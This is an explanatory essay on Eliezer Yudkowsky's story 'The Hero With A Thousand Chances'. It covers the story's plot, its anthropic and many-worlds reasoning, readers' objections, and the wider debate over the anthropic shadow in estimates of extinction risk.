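# "The Hero With A Thousand Chances": Eliezer Yudkowsky's story of a world saved by repeated luck

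## What happens in the story, and how does the hero explain its luck?

*The Hero With A Thousand Chances* is a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence. He posted it on LessWrong, a discussion site he founded about reasoning better, on 31 July 2009, according to the archive of GreaterWrong, an alternative reader for the site. The story is almost entirely one conversation, in which the rulers of a magical world ask a stranger to save them from an enemy. They have already beaten this enemy many times, mostly by absurd coincidence, and they credit the coincidences to a hidden protector. The stranger concludes that no protector exists and that their luck will not continue.

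The story is based on a puzzle about how much people can learn from their own survival, since they couldn't ask the question if they had died. Humanity has also survived all its past dangers, and writers on human extinction disagree about what follows from that.

### The plot

The story opens just after a council called the Eerionnath has used magic to pull the hero out of his home world. The hero, whom Yudkowsky never names, asks a little sourly whether he is really there to fight unspeakable horrors because he is *lucky*. Aerhien, who leads the council, has heard thirty-seven earlier heroes say much the same. She has lived for centuries because a spell that ran out of control left her immortal. The same spell blasted the enemy, killed the hero she loved and ruined their country.

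Her people call the enemy the Dust. It tears down every structure in its path and grinds the pieces into chaos, and after each defeat it returns in a form immune to whatever beat it last time. New tricks have become rare, so the council summons outsiders who may think differently. Even so, most of the heroes who win do it by luck. Aerhien's people know how odd this is. Nobody could be that lucky so often by chance, they reason, so something must be arranging the luck, and they call it the Counter-Force. They have never seen it act openly. (They are not sentimental about the heroes. If one demands slaves or dominions as payment, the council disposes of him and summons another.)

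When the hero asks for an example, a councillor named Ghandhol describes a past hero whose story parodies J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*. That hero sent the whole army of the world against the enemy's strongest fortress as a diversion, while he walked into enemy territory with a single friend, carrying the one piece of magic that the Dust most needed. The Dust captured his mind. Then a hungry creature bit off his finger and accidentally fell into a lava flow, which won the war. The councillors call him the Volcano Suicide Hero, and none of his successors has tried to copy him. The parody supports the story's argument by presenting Tolkien's ending as military history, in which a dreadful plan was rescued by luck.

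The hero says "Ah!" and then, under his breath, "Oh, dear." He asks a series of strange questions and guesses several facts that the council had kept to itself. He concludes that the Counter-Force will not help this time or ever again, and that whatever luck remains is as likely to favour the Dust as its victims. When Ghandhol asks how to restore the Counter-Force, the hero says, "You can't." He announces that he will save the world anyway, by getting rid of the Dust for good, and sends for the records of every hero in the council's history.

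At the end, Ghufhus, the youngest councillor, asks what the Counter-Force was. Aerhien, who has already decided to arrange a fatal accident for Ghufhus for being stupid, also wants to know. The hero replies that it is a long story, and that he would have to explain a lot of other things before the "ahntharhapik principle". The word is "anthropic", spelled as it sounds to people who don't have the concept. The story ends there, and one early reader complained that anybody new to the idea would miss the point.

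### The ideas behind the last word

Nick Bostrom's *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* opens with an example about fishing. Someone catches a hundred fish, all longer than six inches. If his net can't catch smaller fish, he can't learn from the catch whether the pond holds any. An observation selection effect is a similar filter, but it comes from the need for an observer to exist. For example, anyone who asks how easily intelligent life arises on planets like Earth must come from a planet where it did arise. As long as it would have arisen somewhere in either case, its appearance on Earth is equally consistent with it arising easily or rarely.

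The explanation rests on the idea that observers can only find themselves in conditions compatible with their existence. The cosmologist Brandon Carter named this the "anthropic principle" in 1974. By Bostrom's count, other writers have since used the name for more than thirty principles, some of which make much stronger claims, but the story relies only on the modest version.

Bostrom also repeats an anecdote from Francis Bacon about a mistake close to the council's. A picture in a temple shows sailors who made vows to the gods and then escaped shipwreck. A visitor, pressed to admit the power of the gods, asks where he can see the pictures of those who drowned after their vows. Bostrom does not class this as a true observation selection effect, because people on shore could have noticed that the drowned sailors were missing. Aerhien's people cannot notice what is missing, because on the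 hero's account the counterparts of the drowned sailors are whole worlds that were destroyed.

The hero takes those other worlds from quantum mechanics. On the many-worlds interpretation, which goes back to the physicist Hugh Everett in 1957, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in a separate world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002) adds that this splitting happens everywhere, not only in laboratories. The worlds do not all count equally. Each has a number called an amplitude, α, whose squared size, |α|², is the world's measure. The measures add up to one and play the part that probabilities play in ordinary physics. A person with a tiny measure feels exactly as solid as he would with a large one.

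### Ten battles

Take 1,024 worlds, each with an even chance of beating the Dust whenever it comes. After the first battle about 512 of them are left, after the second about 256, then 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2. After the tenth there is about one. (One is the average. With separate coin tosses in each world there might be none, or three.)

The people of the surviving world have won ten battles out of ten. They calculate the odds against this as 1,024 to one and conclude that something has been looking after them. A statistician who knew only their record might apply Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of another success after *s* successes in *n* trials at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For ten victories in ten battles, that gives 11/12, or about 92%.

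The survivors' chance of winning the eleventh battle is one half. Defeat eliminated the other 1,023 worlds, but that didn't make the remaining world's soldiers any better or its enemy any weaker. The many-worlds interpretation gives the same result. If each battle splits a world into two equal branches, the branch with ten victories holds 1/1,024 of the original measure, and the eleventh battle splits that branch in half too. Several of Yudkowsky's readers nevertheless thought that such a record should make the survivors suspect a real protector.

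The story doesn't give the odds or the number of battles. If each of the thirty-seven heroes Aerhien remembers represented one battle at even odds, her world would have had about a one in 137 billion chance of surviving them all.

### The hero's clues

The hero never sets out his reasoning. Yudkowsky supplies the questions and the verdict, and a reader has to rebuild the steps in between.

The hero first asks the councillors whether they know about "the things that things are made of", and whether those things are constantly splitting, "not singly, but in—in groups". He also tries the word "khanfhighur", or "configuration", which the translation cannot handle. In *Joint Configurations*, an essay on quantum mechanics for lay readers, Yudkowsky insists that a configuration always concerns more than one particle. Physics assigns amplitudes to an entire arrangement (a photon here and a photon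 there), not to each photon separately. So if anything splits, whole arrangements split, and with enough particles in the arrangement that means worlds. A yes from the council would have supported the hero's idea that there are other worlds. If there are, somebody somewhere was bound to have a long run of luck that would otherwise be a wild coincidence. But Aerhien's people understand the hand only down to muscle, and below that they know only "sharrak and flom". He says that he was merely looking for confirmation and carries on without it, so the other worlds are a guess on his part and the least secure step in the argument.

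Next he asks whether the Dust, if it won, would destroy the world in a single breath. This has little to do with what the Counter-Force is. He is looking for a mercy. If defeat were instantaneous, the people in every losing branch would vanish before they noticed anything, and everybody who went on having experiences at all would be in a branch that had won. Nobody would ever live through the end. But the Dust spreads slowly, and it uses people as slaves before it kills them. The losers are there to watch, as Yudkowsky confirmed in the comments. The hero flinches at Aerhien's answer, because it means that the people in front of him may well see their luck fail. (The same answer creates a difficulty for his theory, since worlds that are in the middle of losing also contain people who could summon a hero, and readers soon noticed it.)

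He then suggests to the council that the hero they choose often turns out not to be the real one, and that the victory comes through someone else. Nobody has told him this, and Ghandhol replies mildly that he hadn't asked. Of all the clues, this comes closest to a successful prediction. If a guardian worked through the council's champions, the champions should be the ones who win. But selection among worlds requires only that the Dust lose somehow, and a creature slipping beside a lava flow would do as well as a magic sword. Since the champion is one person in a world full of other people and accidents, most of the lucky breaks should happen away from him.

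The hero also observes that the Counter-Force stops the Dust but prevents no other harm. He says it could have saved a thousand children by nudging a pebble, and that it has let such chances pass. The councillors have just told him about one example, the Volcano Suicide Hero, whose country was laid waste while his diversion kept the army busy elsewhere. In another allusion to Tolkien, that hero remained miserable until he sailed away and never returned. Aerhien's dead lover is a further example, though she doesn't mention him. Selection would produce this pattern, because a world where a thousand children die still has people to remember them, and only a final victory for the Dust removes a world from the sample. The pattern is strong evidence against a kindly protector, but much weaker evidence against one that hates the Dust and has no other interests.

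Ghufhus, puzzled that a stranger should know all this, asks whether the hero's world has a Counter-Force too. The hero says no, and adds that the council has never summoned anybody who remembers one and never will, unless it deliberately searches for such a person. Aerhien knows that the council has never summoned one. One reader asked how the hero could have inferred this from his own memory alone, and other readers answered with an argument about measure. Worlds with a very long run of improbable escapes have very little total measure, so a spell that draws heroes from worlds in proportion to measure will almost always bring back people with ordinary histories. If worlds commonly had a Counter-Force, one of the earlier heroes should have recognised the description. This inference depends on how the spell picks its targets, which the story doesn't specify.

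### Why another lucky victory would not be enough

In Aerhien's world, a hero is someone who has good luck, such as the boy whose old sword proves to be magical or the peasant girl who inherits a kingdom. The visitor has just told her that this kind of heroism has run out, so he offers the kind his own world admires. He says that a hero can look at the abyss without flinching when all hope is dead, and that a superhero saves people who *cannot* be saved. He tells the council that theirs is a dead world, and that it will live because he has decided so. When Aerhien calls him "hero," he forbids it until after they have won.

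This is bravado, but the hero's plan to neutralise the Dust once and for all follows from the arithmetic. A world that must fight the same battle for ever will eventually lose, and better odds only delay the loss. At even odds, its chance of surviving the next ten battles is one in 1,024. At 90% per battle, its chance of surviving fifty is only about one in two hundred. The Dust also improves with each round, so the real odds would be worse. Only a victory that ends the series gives the world a lasting chance of survival. The hero asks for historians as well as records because he hopes to find the limit of the Dust's ability to learn. There must be one, he argues, or no amount of luck could have saved the world so far. He also wonders whether someone could build a real Counter-Force.

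Ghufhus objects that others have tried to end the Dust before. The hero answers that if they had succeeded, nobody would have needed to summon him, but adds that he is not quite sure the logic is valid "in a case like this". His answer describes another observation selection effect. Only a world that still has its Dust would have reason to summon heroes, so any summoned hero will hear that every earlier attempt failed, whether permanent victory is nearly impossible or fairly common.

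### Where the story came from

Yudkowsky said in the comments that the idea came to him in a dream. As far as he could recall, it was his first dream to yield a story that worked, though he thought the result was more of a fragment than a story. In the dream he saw events through the hero's eyes. He moved the viewpoint to Aerhien because, from a writer's standpoint, the main character obviously could not be the man who knows the answer. He also dropped an episode in which the previous hero was Albert Einstein, who was afterwards happy only when carving a sculpture of a dragon. That part made no sense to him once he was awake. He thought the hero might be overcomplicating things and said he could think of something else to try, but did not say what.

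Yudkowsky confirmed several of the allusions. The line about the superhero is a direct reference to *Fate/stay night*, a Japanese visual novel, and the line about the abyss comes from a fan fiction crossover of the anime *Neon Genesis Evangelion* and the war game *Warhammer 40,000*. While writing Aerhien, he noticed that she resembled Shiara the Silver, a character in Rick Cook's fantasy novel *Wizard's Bane*, and he revised the description after readers noticed it too.

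Some readers took the Dust for entropy, others for runaway nanotechnology. Yudkowsky replied that he was not sure what it was, but that it does learn. He had imagined something as alien as natural selection, though it works differently, and as single-minded as a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical artificial intelligence that would turn everything within reach into paperclips because it has no other goal.

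The title looks like a play on *The Hero with a Thousand Faces*, in which Joseph Campbell claimed that all hero myths follow one pattern, the "monomyth". The allusion would suit a story in which one hero after another plays the same part. But Yudkowsky does not mention Campbell in his notes on the story's origin, and in the blurb on his fiction page he asks only what the mysterious Counter-Force is. The link to Campbell is a reasonable guess based only on the title's wording.

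## Does the evidence in the story support the hero's explanation?

The calculation with 1,024 worlds assumed that none of them had a real protector. If even a few did, the survivors of a long war should suspect they live in one of them. A reader raised this in the comments on *The Hero With A Thousand Chances* and concluded, from the hero's own anthropic reasoning, that the Counter-Force almost certainly exists, whether as an intelligent agent, a physical force, a principle of magic or a rule of a simulation. Nobody in the thread made a more damaging objection. Yudkowsky replied that he had been waiting to see how long someone would take to point it out.

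### The odds of a real Counter-Force

The reader compared two kinds of world that differ only in whether they have a real Counter-Force. The reader assumed that worlds with more complicated laws have less measure, or weight, so protected worlds start with less. But they survive every attack, while unprotected worlds lose some of their branches each time, so protected worlds make up a growing share of the survivors.

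Suppose that one world in a million has a protector and that the rest have an even chance in each battle. After *n* battles, the ratio of protected to unprotected worlds among the survivors is about 2ⁿ to 1,000,000. After ten battles, the ratio is roughly one to a thousand, and the hero's explanation still looks good. After 20, the two kinds are about equally common. After 37, protected worlds outnumber the others by about 137,000 to 1. A hero who landed in a surviving world at random would then have roughly one chance in 275,000 of seeing it lose the next battle, which is close to the opposite of what he tells Aerhien.

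The argument doesn't require many worlds. Someone who believed in a single world, and who began by giving a protector one chance in a million, would get the same answer by the same calculation. The difficulty of the battles matters much more than the starting figure. If only one world in a trillion has a protector, the crossover moves from 20 battles to 40. But if unprotected worlds win nine battles out of ten, then after 37 victories they still outnumber the protected ones by about 20,000 to 1, and the hero is probably right.

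The hero needs to know how many victories there were and how unlikely each one was, but Yudkowsky gives neither number. The figure of 37 counts the heroes who said on arrival, more or less, that they were there because they were lucky. It leaves out heroes who said something else and any champions from before the council began summoning outsiders. But some of the 37 may have demanded slaves and never fought, and some may have won with a new trick, so the true number of lucky victories could be well above or below 37.

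One commenter objected that the hero should have checked the records before drawing a conclusion, because the probability of a real Counter-Force depends exponentially on how many times the world has been saved. The hero sends for the records only after he has announced his verdict. Yudkowsky replied that Aerhien's spoken remarks alone suggest there have been many lucky heroes. The commenter agreed, but thought this counted even more against the hero's explanation. The anthropic explanation becomes less plausible as the record grows, and a thousand wins at even odds would favour a real Counter-Force by about 300 orders of magnitude, enough to outweigh almost any initial doubt.

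Another reader nearly made the same complaint but dropped it because the hero correctly guesses that the council's chosen champion often isn't the one who wins. That guess is impressive, but it isn't strong enough evidence to cancel odds of 137,000 to 1. The pattern would have to be 137,000 times as likely under selection as under a protector, and a hidden protector might also work through whoever happened to be in the right place. The hero's other good guess, that no earlier hero remembered a Counter-Force, is even weaker evidence. If protectors exist in one world in a million, a few dozen visitors would be very unlikely to include anyone from such a world.

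### Yudkowsky's two repairs

Yudkowsky had prepared an answer. He proposed that when the Dust destroys a world, it compresses the probability out of it, and that probability ends up in other worlds. He called them "squeezed worlds".

This rescues the hero's explanation only if the measure of the worlds that lose goes to close neighbours, such as the branch in which the same battle was won. Yudkowsky didn't specify where it goes. Suppose the unprotected worlds have a total measure of 1 and the protected ones a millionth, and half of the unprotected measure is in worlds that lose the first battle. If the Dust always moves the lost measure to the unprotected worlds that won, their total returns to 1 after every battle, the protected worlds stay at a millionth, and the hero's explanation survives any number of victories. But if all the survivors share the lost measure in proportion to what they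 already have, both kinds grow by the same factor and the protected worlds catch up exactly as fast as before.

He then thought of an answer he liked better, in which the Dust makes the world split in a way that adds measure. A world stops gaining measure once it gets rid of the Dust for good, and it summons nobody if the Dust takes over. Most of the measure among worlds that can still summon a hero should then belong to worlds like Aerhien's, which have neither won nor lost.

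This accounts for the victorious worlds but not, by itself, for the protected ones. If the Dust doubles a world's measure before each battle, an unprotected world doubles and then loses half, so it stays level. A world with a real Counter-Force and a Dust that keeps coming back doubles and loses nothing, so it gains on the others as fast as it did without the splitting. The repair works only if a real Counter-Force would have finished the Dust off or prevented the splitting. It is fair to expect the first from something that cares only about stopping the Dust and has had centuries to do it. But then the argument depends mainly on the Dust's constant return, and the splitting adds little.

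Yudkowsky also suggested, between these two answers, that the summoning spell might need the Dust to work. A reader liked this because it would explain why no victorious worlds turn up to trade across universes.

Neither repair carries over to ordinary quantum mechanics, where a split divides a world's measure among its branches and the total never changes. The closest thing to an exception is "mangled worlds", a proposal by the economist Robin Hanson (2003) in *When Worlds Collide*, which Yudkowsky mentioned as a comparison. If people simply count the worlds in which each outcome occurs, the many-worlds interpretation seems to predict that all outcomes are equally frequent, but experiments show frequencies that follow measure. To solve this problem, Hanson suggested that branches never separate quite perfectly, and that the slight remaining contact lets large worlds wreck very small ones.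 Observers in a mangled world might cease to exist, or might remember events from a larger world. If the size below which worlds get mangled falls in the right place, counting the remaining worlds gives the observed frequencies.

In this theory, a world gets mangled because it is *small*, regardless of what happens to the people in it. The winning and losing branches of an even battle are the same size, so mangling wouldn't favour the winners. It also wouldn't transfer a ruined world's measure to its luckier neighbour. Hanson added that the theory's predictions might well turn out to be false. But even if they are all true, they don't help explain away a long run of real escapes.

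One reader asked whether the same argument proves that a God keeps rescuing life in our own world. One reply was that our world has had far fewer lucky coincidences than Aerhien's, and probably no more than any intelligent species would find in its past. By the odds above, a short or unremarkable record leaves a protector about as unlikely as it was at the start. Someone else asked how often humanity has narrowly escaped nuclear annihilation. The answer was that nobody knows exactly how often, or how close it really came, whereas the Dust conquers so gradually and openly that Aerhien's people notice every escape.

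### The worlds whose luck has run out

One commenter raised another difficulty. Because the Dust is slow, a world that has just lost should have plenty of time to summon another hero, and the council would tell that hero that they used to have a Counter-Force but it seems to have mysteriously stopped. The commenter thought such worlds should be far more common than Aerhien's. Yet the story's hero arrives in a world where the luck has held until then, which the commenter considered "more than a small ding" against a purely anthropic explanation.

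The strength of this evidence again depends on the odds of winning each battle. At even odds, each battle leaves one world with its first loss for every world that remains unbeaten. If both then summon a hero, he has an even chance of finding an unbroken record in an unprotected world, and he is certain to find one in a protected world, so his observation favours a real Counter-Force by two to one. If unprotected worlds win only one battle in ten, it favours one by ten to one, and by more if the losers desperately summon hero after hero. This evidence doesn't add to the 137,000 to 1, because that figure already excludes every world that has lost a battle.

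A reply posted 13 years after the story supposes that the Dust needs one year to destroy a world and the summoning ritual needs two years to charge. A losing world then never finishes its summoning, so every hero hears about an unbroken run of victories. Nothing in the story contradicts this, since Yudkowsky never says how long a summoning takes. But the council's policy of disposing of a greedy hero and sending for another suggests that replacements are fairly easy to get, which fits poorly with a two-year charge. A council that began its summonings long before the Dust was due back could perhaps wait that long. Yudkowsky's second repair also needs something like this, because it assumes that worlds under the Dust summon nobody.

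One reader noticed that if the Dust conquers slowly, the anthropic principle seems to apply to the hero's being summoned and not to the people's survival. People in a losing world are still alive to observe it for as long as the conquest lasts, so their existence alone can't guarantee a history of repeated luck. The ability to complete a summoning could guarantee one, if the ritual does take two years.

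### A simulation or an author

ShardPhoenix, another commenter, thought the hero should have considered a rigged simulation much more likely than a "quantum luckworld", and pointed out that a rigged simulation might well carry on as before. The hero has just heard the plot of *The Lord of the Rings* told as history, and one reader would have assumed, in his place, that some kind of writer was involved. Another attributed the resemblance to the translation, which might have replaced a local story with a similar one that English speakers know. A third said the Counter-Force was obviously narrative necessity, unless Yudkowsky wanted to claim that he had analysed billions of fictional worlds and written only about the one that survived.

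There was a serious argument behind the joke. The victories either were coincidences or had some underlying reason, and coincidence is the better explanation only if every possible reason was even less probable to begin with. A simulation, a game show and a work of fiction are all improbable, but perhaps less so than dozens of coin tosses all coming up heads. Each counts as another kind of real Counter-Force when calculating the odds.

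Someone objected that an author and the anthropic principle both pick out worlds in which the protagonist survives, and that the anthropic principle is preferable because it needs no outside creator. The reply was that they pick out different worlds. Selection by survival favours the least improbable escape, while a storyteller will pass over an easy victory for a narrow one. Suppose that a sound plan defeats the Dust in one world in a hundred, and that an accident like the one at the volcano defeats it in one world in a million. Survivors who remember the sound plan will then outnumber those who remember the accident by 10,000 to 1.

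The volcano episode looks much more like the storyteller's work. The hero has a partial defence. The Dust becomes immune to everything that beats it, so sound plans get used up, and in the end a ridiculous accident may be the most likely escape left. This could explain why the victory was an accident, but not why the world first came so close to defeat. Worlds where nobody carried the Dust's most coveted prize into enemy territory undefended should, other things being equal, have survived more often. But Ghandhol picked this episode to cover an awkward silence after the hero had asked Aerhien for an example of luck, and a younger councillor immediately called it an extreme case. One hand-picked story can't show what the typical victory was like, though the records could.

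One reader argued that the story's magic is already strong evidence of a simulation. Spells reach across universes and the world resists analysis into simpler parts, whereas the universe running a simulation could be much simpler than the one it displays. Yudkowsky replied that magic would be astonishing in reality, where it has never happened, but that by writing the story he had stipulated that magic happens there and isn't unusual. It therefore gives the hero no reason to suspect a simulation. The reader accepted this as part of the suspension of disbelief.

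That accounts for the magic but not the luck. An author can make his hero as skeptical of simulations as he likes, but if each victory has even odds, about ten more victories will offset each extra factor of a thousand in that skepticism.

### The unlucky branch

Another commenter suggested that everybody had perhaps been too pessimistic. In this version there are still many worlds, but the hero wins in all of them, and they split over whether the Dust finds a new way to attack. In some worlds the first victory is final, in others the second or the fiftieth, and once at peace they stop summoning heroes. If the Dust has an even chance of coming back after each defeat, then after ten victories 1,023 worlds out of 1,024 are safe, and most copies of Aerhien live in them. A newly summoned hero can only land in the remaining world, where he hears about an endless war and thinks the world is doomed.

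This is an appealing explanation for why the Dust always returns, and it makes the hero's plan to end the war look less desperate, since most worlds have managed it. But it leaves the lucky victories as puzzling as before. If the hero always wins, something must be making him win, and if he sometimes loses, the destroyed worlds must be counted again.

Selection might also have shaped the enemy. Another reader imagined the Dust as self-replicating matter that can jump between worlds. Each hero's tactic would destroy it in some branches and fail in others, and the next attack would come from whatever had survived. The Dust would then seem to learn from its defeats without learning anything, although Yudkowsky himself thinks it does learn.

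The council may have misjudged its own methods for a similar reason. One commenter recalled an experiment in which rats received a treat exactly 30 seconds after entering a cage, whatever they did. Each rat settled on its own ritual, such as turning in circles or standing on its hind legs, and the ritual always "worked". Aerhien's people might have survived a few times with a hero around and credited the hero, while other surviving worlds credited something else. A second reader objected that the people's strategies affect how many worlds survive. If summoning heroes improves the chances even slightly in each battle, worlds that do it will be over-represented among the survivors of a long war. That is some reason to think the summonings helped, even if none of the heroes was lucky.

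## Does surviving past dangers show that they were small?

The hero relies on two claims that few people dispute: survivors always look back on an unbroken record of survival, however bad the odds were, and their past luck doesn't protect them next time. It is easy to move from these to the stronger claim that survival is no evidence that the danger was small, since survivors would see the same record either way. This is the strong form of what writers on extinction call the anthropic shadow. The hero never asserts it, and the term doesn't appear in the story. If it is true, more than eighty years without a nuclear war give no reason to think that the risk of one was ever low.

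### The collider that broke down

In September 2008 the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, broke down. Some people feared that its collisions would destroy the Earth, perhaps by creating a black hole, and online commenters suggested that people could only ever see it fail, because nobody would survive if it worked. Yudkowsky (2008), in *How Many LHC Failures Is Too Many?*, thought this premature, since the machine wasn't yet due to collide anything. But he asked whether it would take 10, 20 or 50 failures for people to consider this explanation, and whether after 100 they would keep the collider ready and fire it only in an emergency such as nuclear terrorism.

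One commenter, Z. M. Davis, worked out an answer. Davis started with odds of a billion to one against the collider being deadly, and assumed that a harmless collider would have a one in five chance of failing at each attempt. If the collider is deadly, survivors see only failures, so each failure is five times as likely as it would be with a harmless collider. Thirteen failures multiply the odds by 5¹³, or about 1.2 billion, which makes the collider slightly more likely than not to be deadly.

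Another commenter, simon, objected that the failures are no evidence. In Davis's example, the collider fails one time in five whether or not it is deadly, and a deadly one kills everyone the other four times. So the chance that it fails *and* somebody is alive to notice is one in five on both hypotheses. Davis had counted only the cases in which people survive, which left out the four in five in which a deadly collider works and kills everyone.

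Most of the dispute over the anthropic shadow is about that step. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) describes the same choice in a debate about the origin of life: people can treat the fact that life exists as evidence, or take it for granted from the start. Taking survival for granted has odd consequences. A commenter on *Horrible LHC Inconsistency* pointed out that it leaves people no reason to care about threats of annihilation. (The reply was that the probabilities people use to predict their own experiences may differ from those they should use to make decisions.) Firing the collider after a terrorist attack would also do no good. Another reader, Yvain, imagined ten branches, one of which suffers an attack. Destroying that branch changes nothing for the people in the other nine.

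Some forum writers apply similar reasoning to artificial intelligence. They expect future coincidences to delay dangerous AI, such as a war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Their reason is that only people in branches where AI is delayed will be around to look back. There are good reasons to doubt this. Under Yudkowsky's collider post, a commenter called steven argued that this kind of selection would favour worlds that were never inclined to build the collider, since those worlds survive without a string of improbable accidents. And although survivors might look back on a lucky war, anyone looking ahead should give that war its ordinary probability and, if AI really is that dangerous, expect to be in one of the branches it destroys.

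### The case for a bias

In *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, the Belgrade astronomer Ćirković (2007) expressed the argument as a formula in which P is the chance that a catastrophe happens in some period of the past and Q is the chance that humanity survives it. His example resembles the eruption of Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago, which by one speculative account left only about a thousand people alive.

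There are three possibilities. With probability 1 − P nothing happens. With probability PQ the catastrophe happens and people survive it. With probability P(1 − Q) it happens and they don't. Only the first two leave anyone to study the record, so the chance that a survivor finds a catastrophe in it is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

Ćirković divides the true chance, P, by this figure to get an "overconfidence parameter", η:

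η = (1 − P + PQ) / Q.

If P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, then out of 1,000 worlds, 500 have an eruption and 50 of those survive. Adding the 500 worlds without an eruption gives 550 inhabited worlds, of which 50, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption was one in two, which is 5.5 times as high, and the formula gives the same ratio: 0.55 / 0.1 = 5.5. For very rare catastrophes, η approaches 1/Q, which is 10 when Q = 0.1. As Q falls to zero, η grows without limit.

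In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom repeated the formula and the example and named the effect. Their clearest illustration is the record of impact craters. Nobody could discover that an asteroid 100 kilometres wide had hit the Earth in the last million years, however common such asteroids are. They expected similar gaps for supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and giant solar flares, wherever the estimates rest mainly on the Earth's history. Evidence from beyond the Earth reduces the problem. For example, astronomers can look for asteroids directly and count exploding stars in other galaxies.

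For events that nobody could survive, the paper concludes that people should have no confidence in estimates based on history. This conclusion challenged an argument for the safety of particle accelerators. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees had argued that cosmic rays strike the Earth and the Moon with far more energy than any planned accelerator could produce, and that both have survived this for about 4.5 billion years. The Large Hadron Collider's own safety study used a similar argument. Ćirković and colleagues replied that a vacuum collapse, one of the feared accidents, has Q = 0, so the Earth's long survival does not show that the risk is small.

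### Why long survival counts

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but thinks it answers the wrong question. If the chance of an eruption is one in two, survivors should expect to find eruptions in only about one period in eleven. But a geologist starts from the record and wants to know the chance. Thomas says that if a long record shows eruptions in one period in eleven, the geologist should conclude that the chance is about one in eleven.

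In his example, Supervolcano, each generation on Earth faces the same chance P of an eruption, and life survives each eruption with a known chance Q. Jack, who lives after many generations, wants to estimate P. To keep the numbers small, suppose he looks back over eleven periods and finds one eruption, and that Q = 0.1 as before. He might compare two hypotheses, P = 1/2 and P = 1/11.

| Evidence | Probability if P = 1/2 | Probability if P = 1/11 | Odds |
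|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives all eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% | 281 to 1 for P = 1/11 |
| Survivors find exactly one eruption | 39% | 9.9% | 3.9 to 1 for P = 1/2 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 72 to 1 for P = 1/11 |

The middle row shows the anthropic shadow. Once Jack takes his survival for granted, a single eruption suggests that eruptions are more common than they look. But his survival was strong evidence that they are rare, and when he counts both he gets 72 to 1, the same as if he had treated eruptions like coin tosses. The value of Q doesn't affect this figure. Thomas calls ignoring the evidence from survival base-rate neglect, the same error as trusting a medical test while ignoring how common the disease is.

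A defender of the shadow could object that Jack isn't entitled to use the first row, because he could never have observed anything else. Thomas answers with a series of cases. Suppose someone tosses a coin many times to find out how often it lands heads, and a dog that sometimes barks at heads stays silent. Once the person has counted the heads, the dog's silence is no further evidence of how often the coin lands heads. Likewise, once Jill, a Martian in no danger from volcanoes, has counted the Earth's eruptions, the fact that none was fatal is no further evidence about P. Jill has no selection effect to worry about, because she could have found a dead planet, while Jack could not. But he and Jill know the same history, and it is hard to see how he could learn anything about volcanoes from the fact that he is Jack.

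Thomas replies to Bostrom's example of a fishing net that can't catch small fish by arguing that the net's history matters. If somebody designed it to catch every fish in the pond, its wide holes are evidence that the pond has no small ones. In the same way, Jack's place at the end of a long line of generations is evidence that eruptions are rare. Thomas thinks that even if every eruption were fatal, so that Jack was bound to find none, Jack should conclude that P is close to zero, as he would after seeing a coin land tails a thousand times.

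Thomas finds the same omission in a 2019 estimate of humanity's natural extinction rate by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall. Our species has lasted about 200,000 years. Surviving that long is about a million times more likely if the yearly risk of extinction is one in 100 million than if it is seven in 100,000. The researchers worried that humans might have needed most of that time to become able to study their past, in which case any human who studied it would find a long past. In the extreme case, their correction makes the 200,000 years worthless as evidence. Thomas points out that it does so by assuming that humans survived long enough to study their past, when that survival is most of the evidence.

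### Which observers count?

Thomas acknowledges a gap in the series of cases. A coin toss doesn't normally change how many people will ever exist, but a fatal eruption does, and on some theories of anthropic reasoning that difference matters. The two best-known theories are the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA). *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, a post on GreaterWrong, describes both as ways of drawing lots. Under SSA, you reason as if someone had picked a universe according to its prior probability, leaving out empty ones, and then picked you at random from its inhabitants. SIA is the same except that the first draw also favours universes in proportion to their population.

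The two disagree about the "doomsday argument". Suppose humanity will total either a billion or a trillion people, with equal probability, and you learn that you are the 45,639,104th. Under SSA, this favours the small total by 1,000 to 1, because you are a thousand times more likely to have that place among a billion people than among a trillion. SIA starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the large total, so learning your place brings the odds back to even.

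SSA and SIA agree about the Cold War, and neither supports an anthropic shadow. The post supposes that a cold war carries either a 99% or a 10% risk of extinction, with equal probability, and that a billion people live before it and another billion after it if humanity survives. Someone who lives afterwards must be in a universe that survived, which had a 1% chance in the first case and a 90% chance in the second. Under SSA, the probability that the risk was high therefore falls from 50% to 1.1%, or odds of 90 to 1 against. Under SIA, it starts slightly lower, at 43.6%, because universes that suffer extinction contain fewer people, and ends at the same odds.

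This agreement depends on assuming that all the surviving universes have the same population. Suppose high-risk humanity soon dies of something else, while low-risk humanity goes on to have a hundred times as many people in all. SSA then favours high risk by a factor of 100, and the 90 to 1 odds become roughly even. But this shift is the doomsday argument again, and it would apply just as well to people who had never had a cold war.

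### King's deadly coin

In 2023 Christopher King, another writer on LessWrong, tried to avoid choosing an anthropic theory by asking which way of reasoning a person would want to follow if they chose it before the danger began. In his example, a coin has sides marked zero and one. The coin is equally likely to be fair or to always land zero, and if it ever lands one, the player dies. Before each toss, the player states the probability of a one. A friend called Timmy receives more cookies the more accurate the forecast is, and he keeps them even if the player dies.

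After seven zeros in a row, a player who believes in the shadow still thinks the coin is as likely to be fair as to always land zero, and so puts the chance of death on the next toss at 1 in 4. The ordinary calculation takes into account that a fair coin had only a 1 in 128 chance of landing zero seven times. This makes the odds 128 to 1 that the coin always lands zero, and the chance of death 1 in 258. A player who sets the policy in advance does best for Timmy by using the 1 in 258 estimate.

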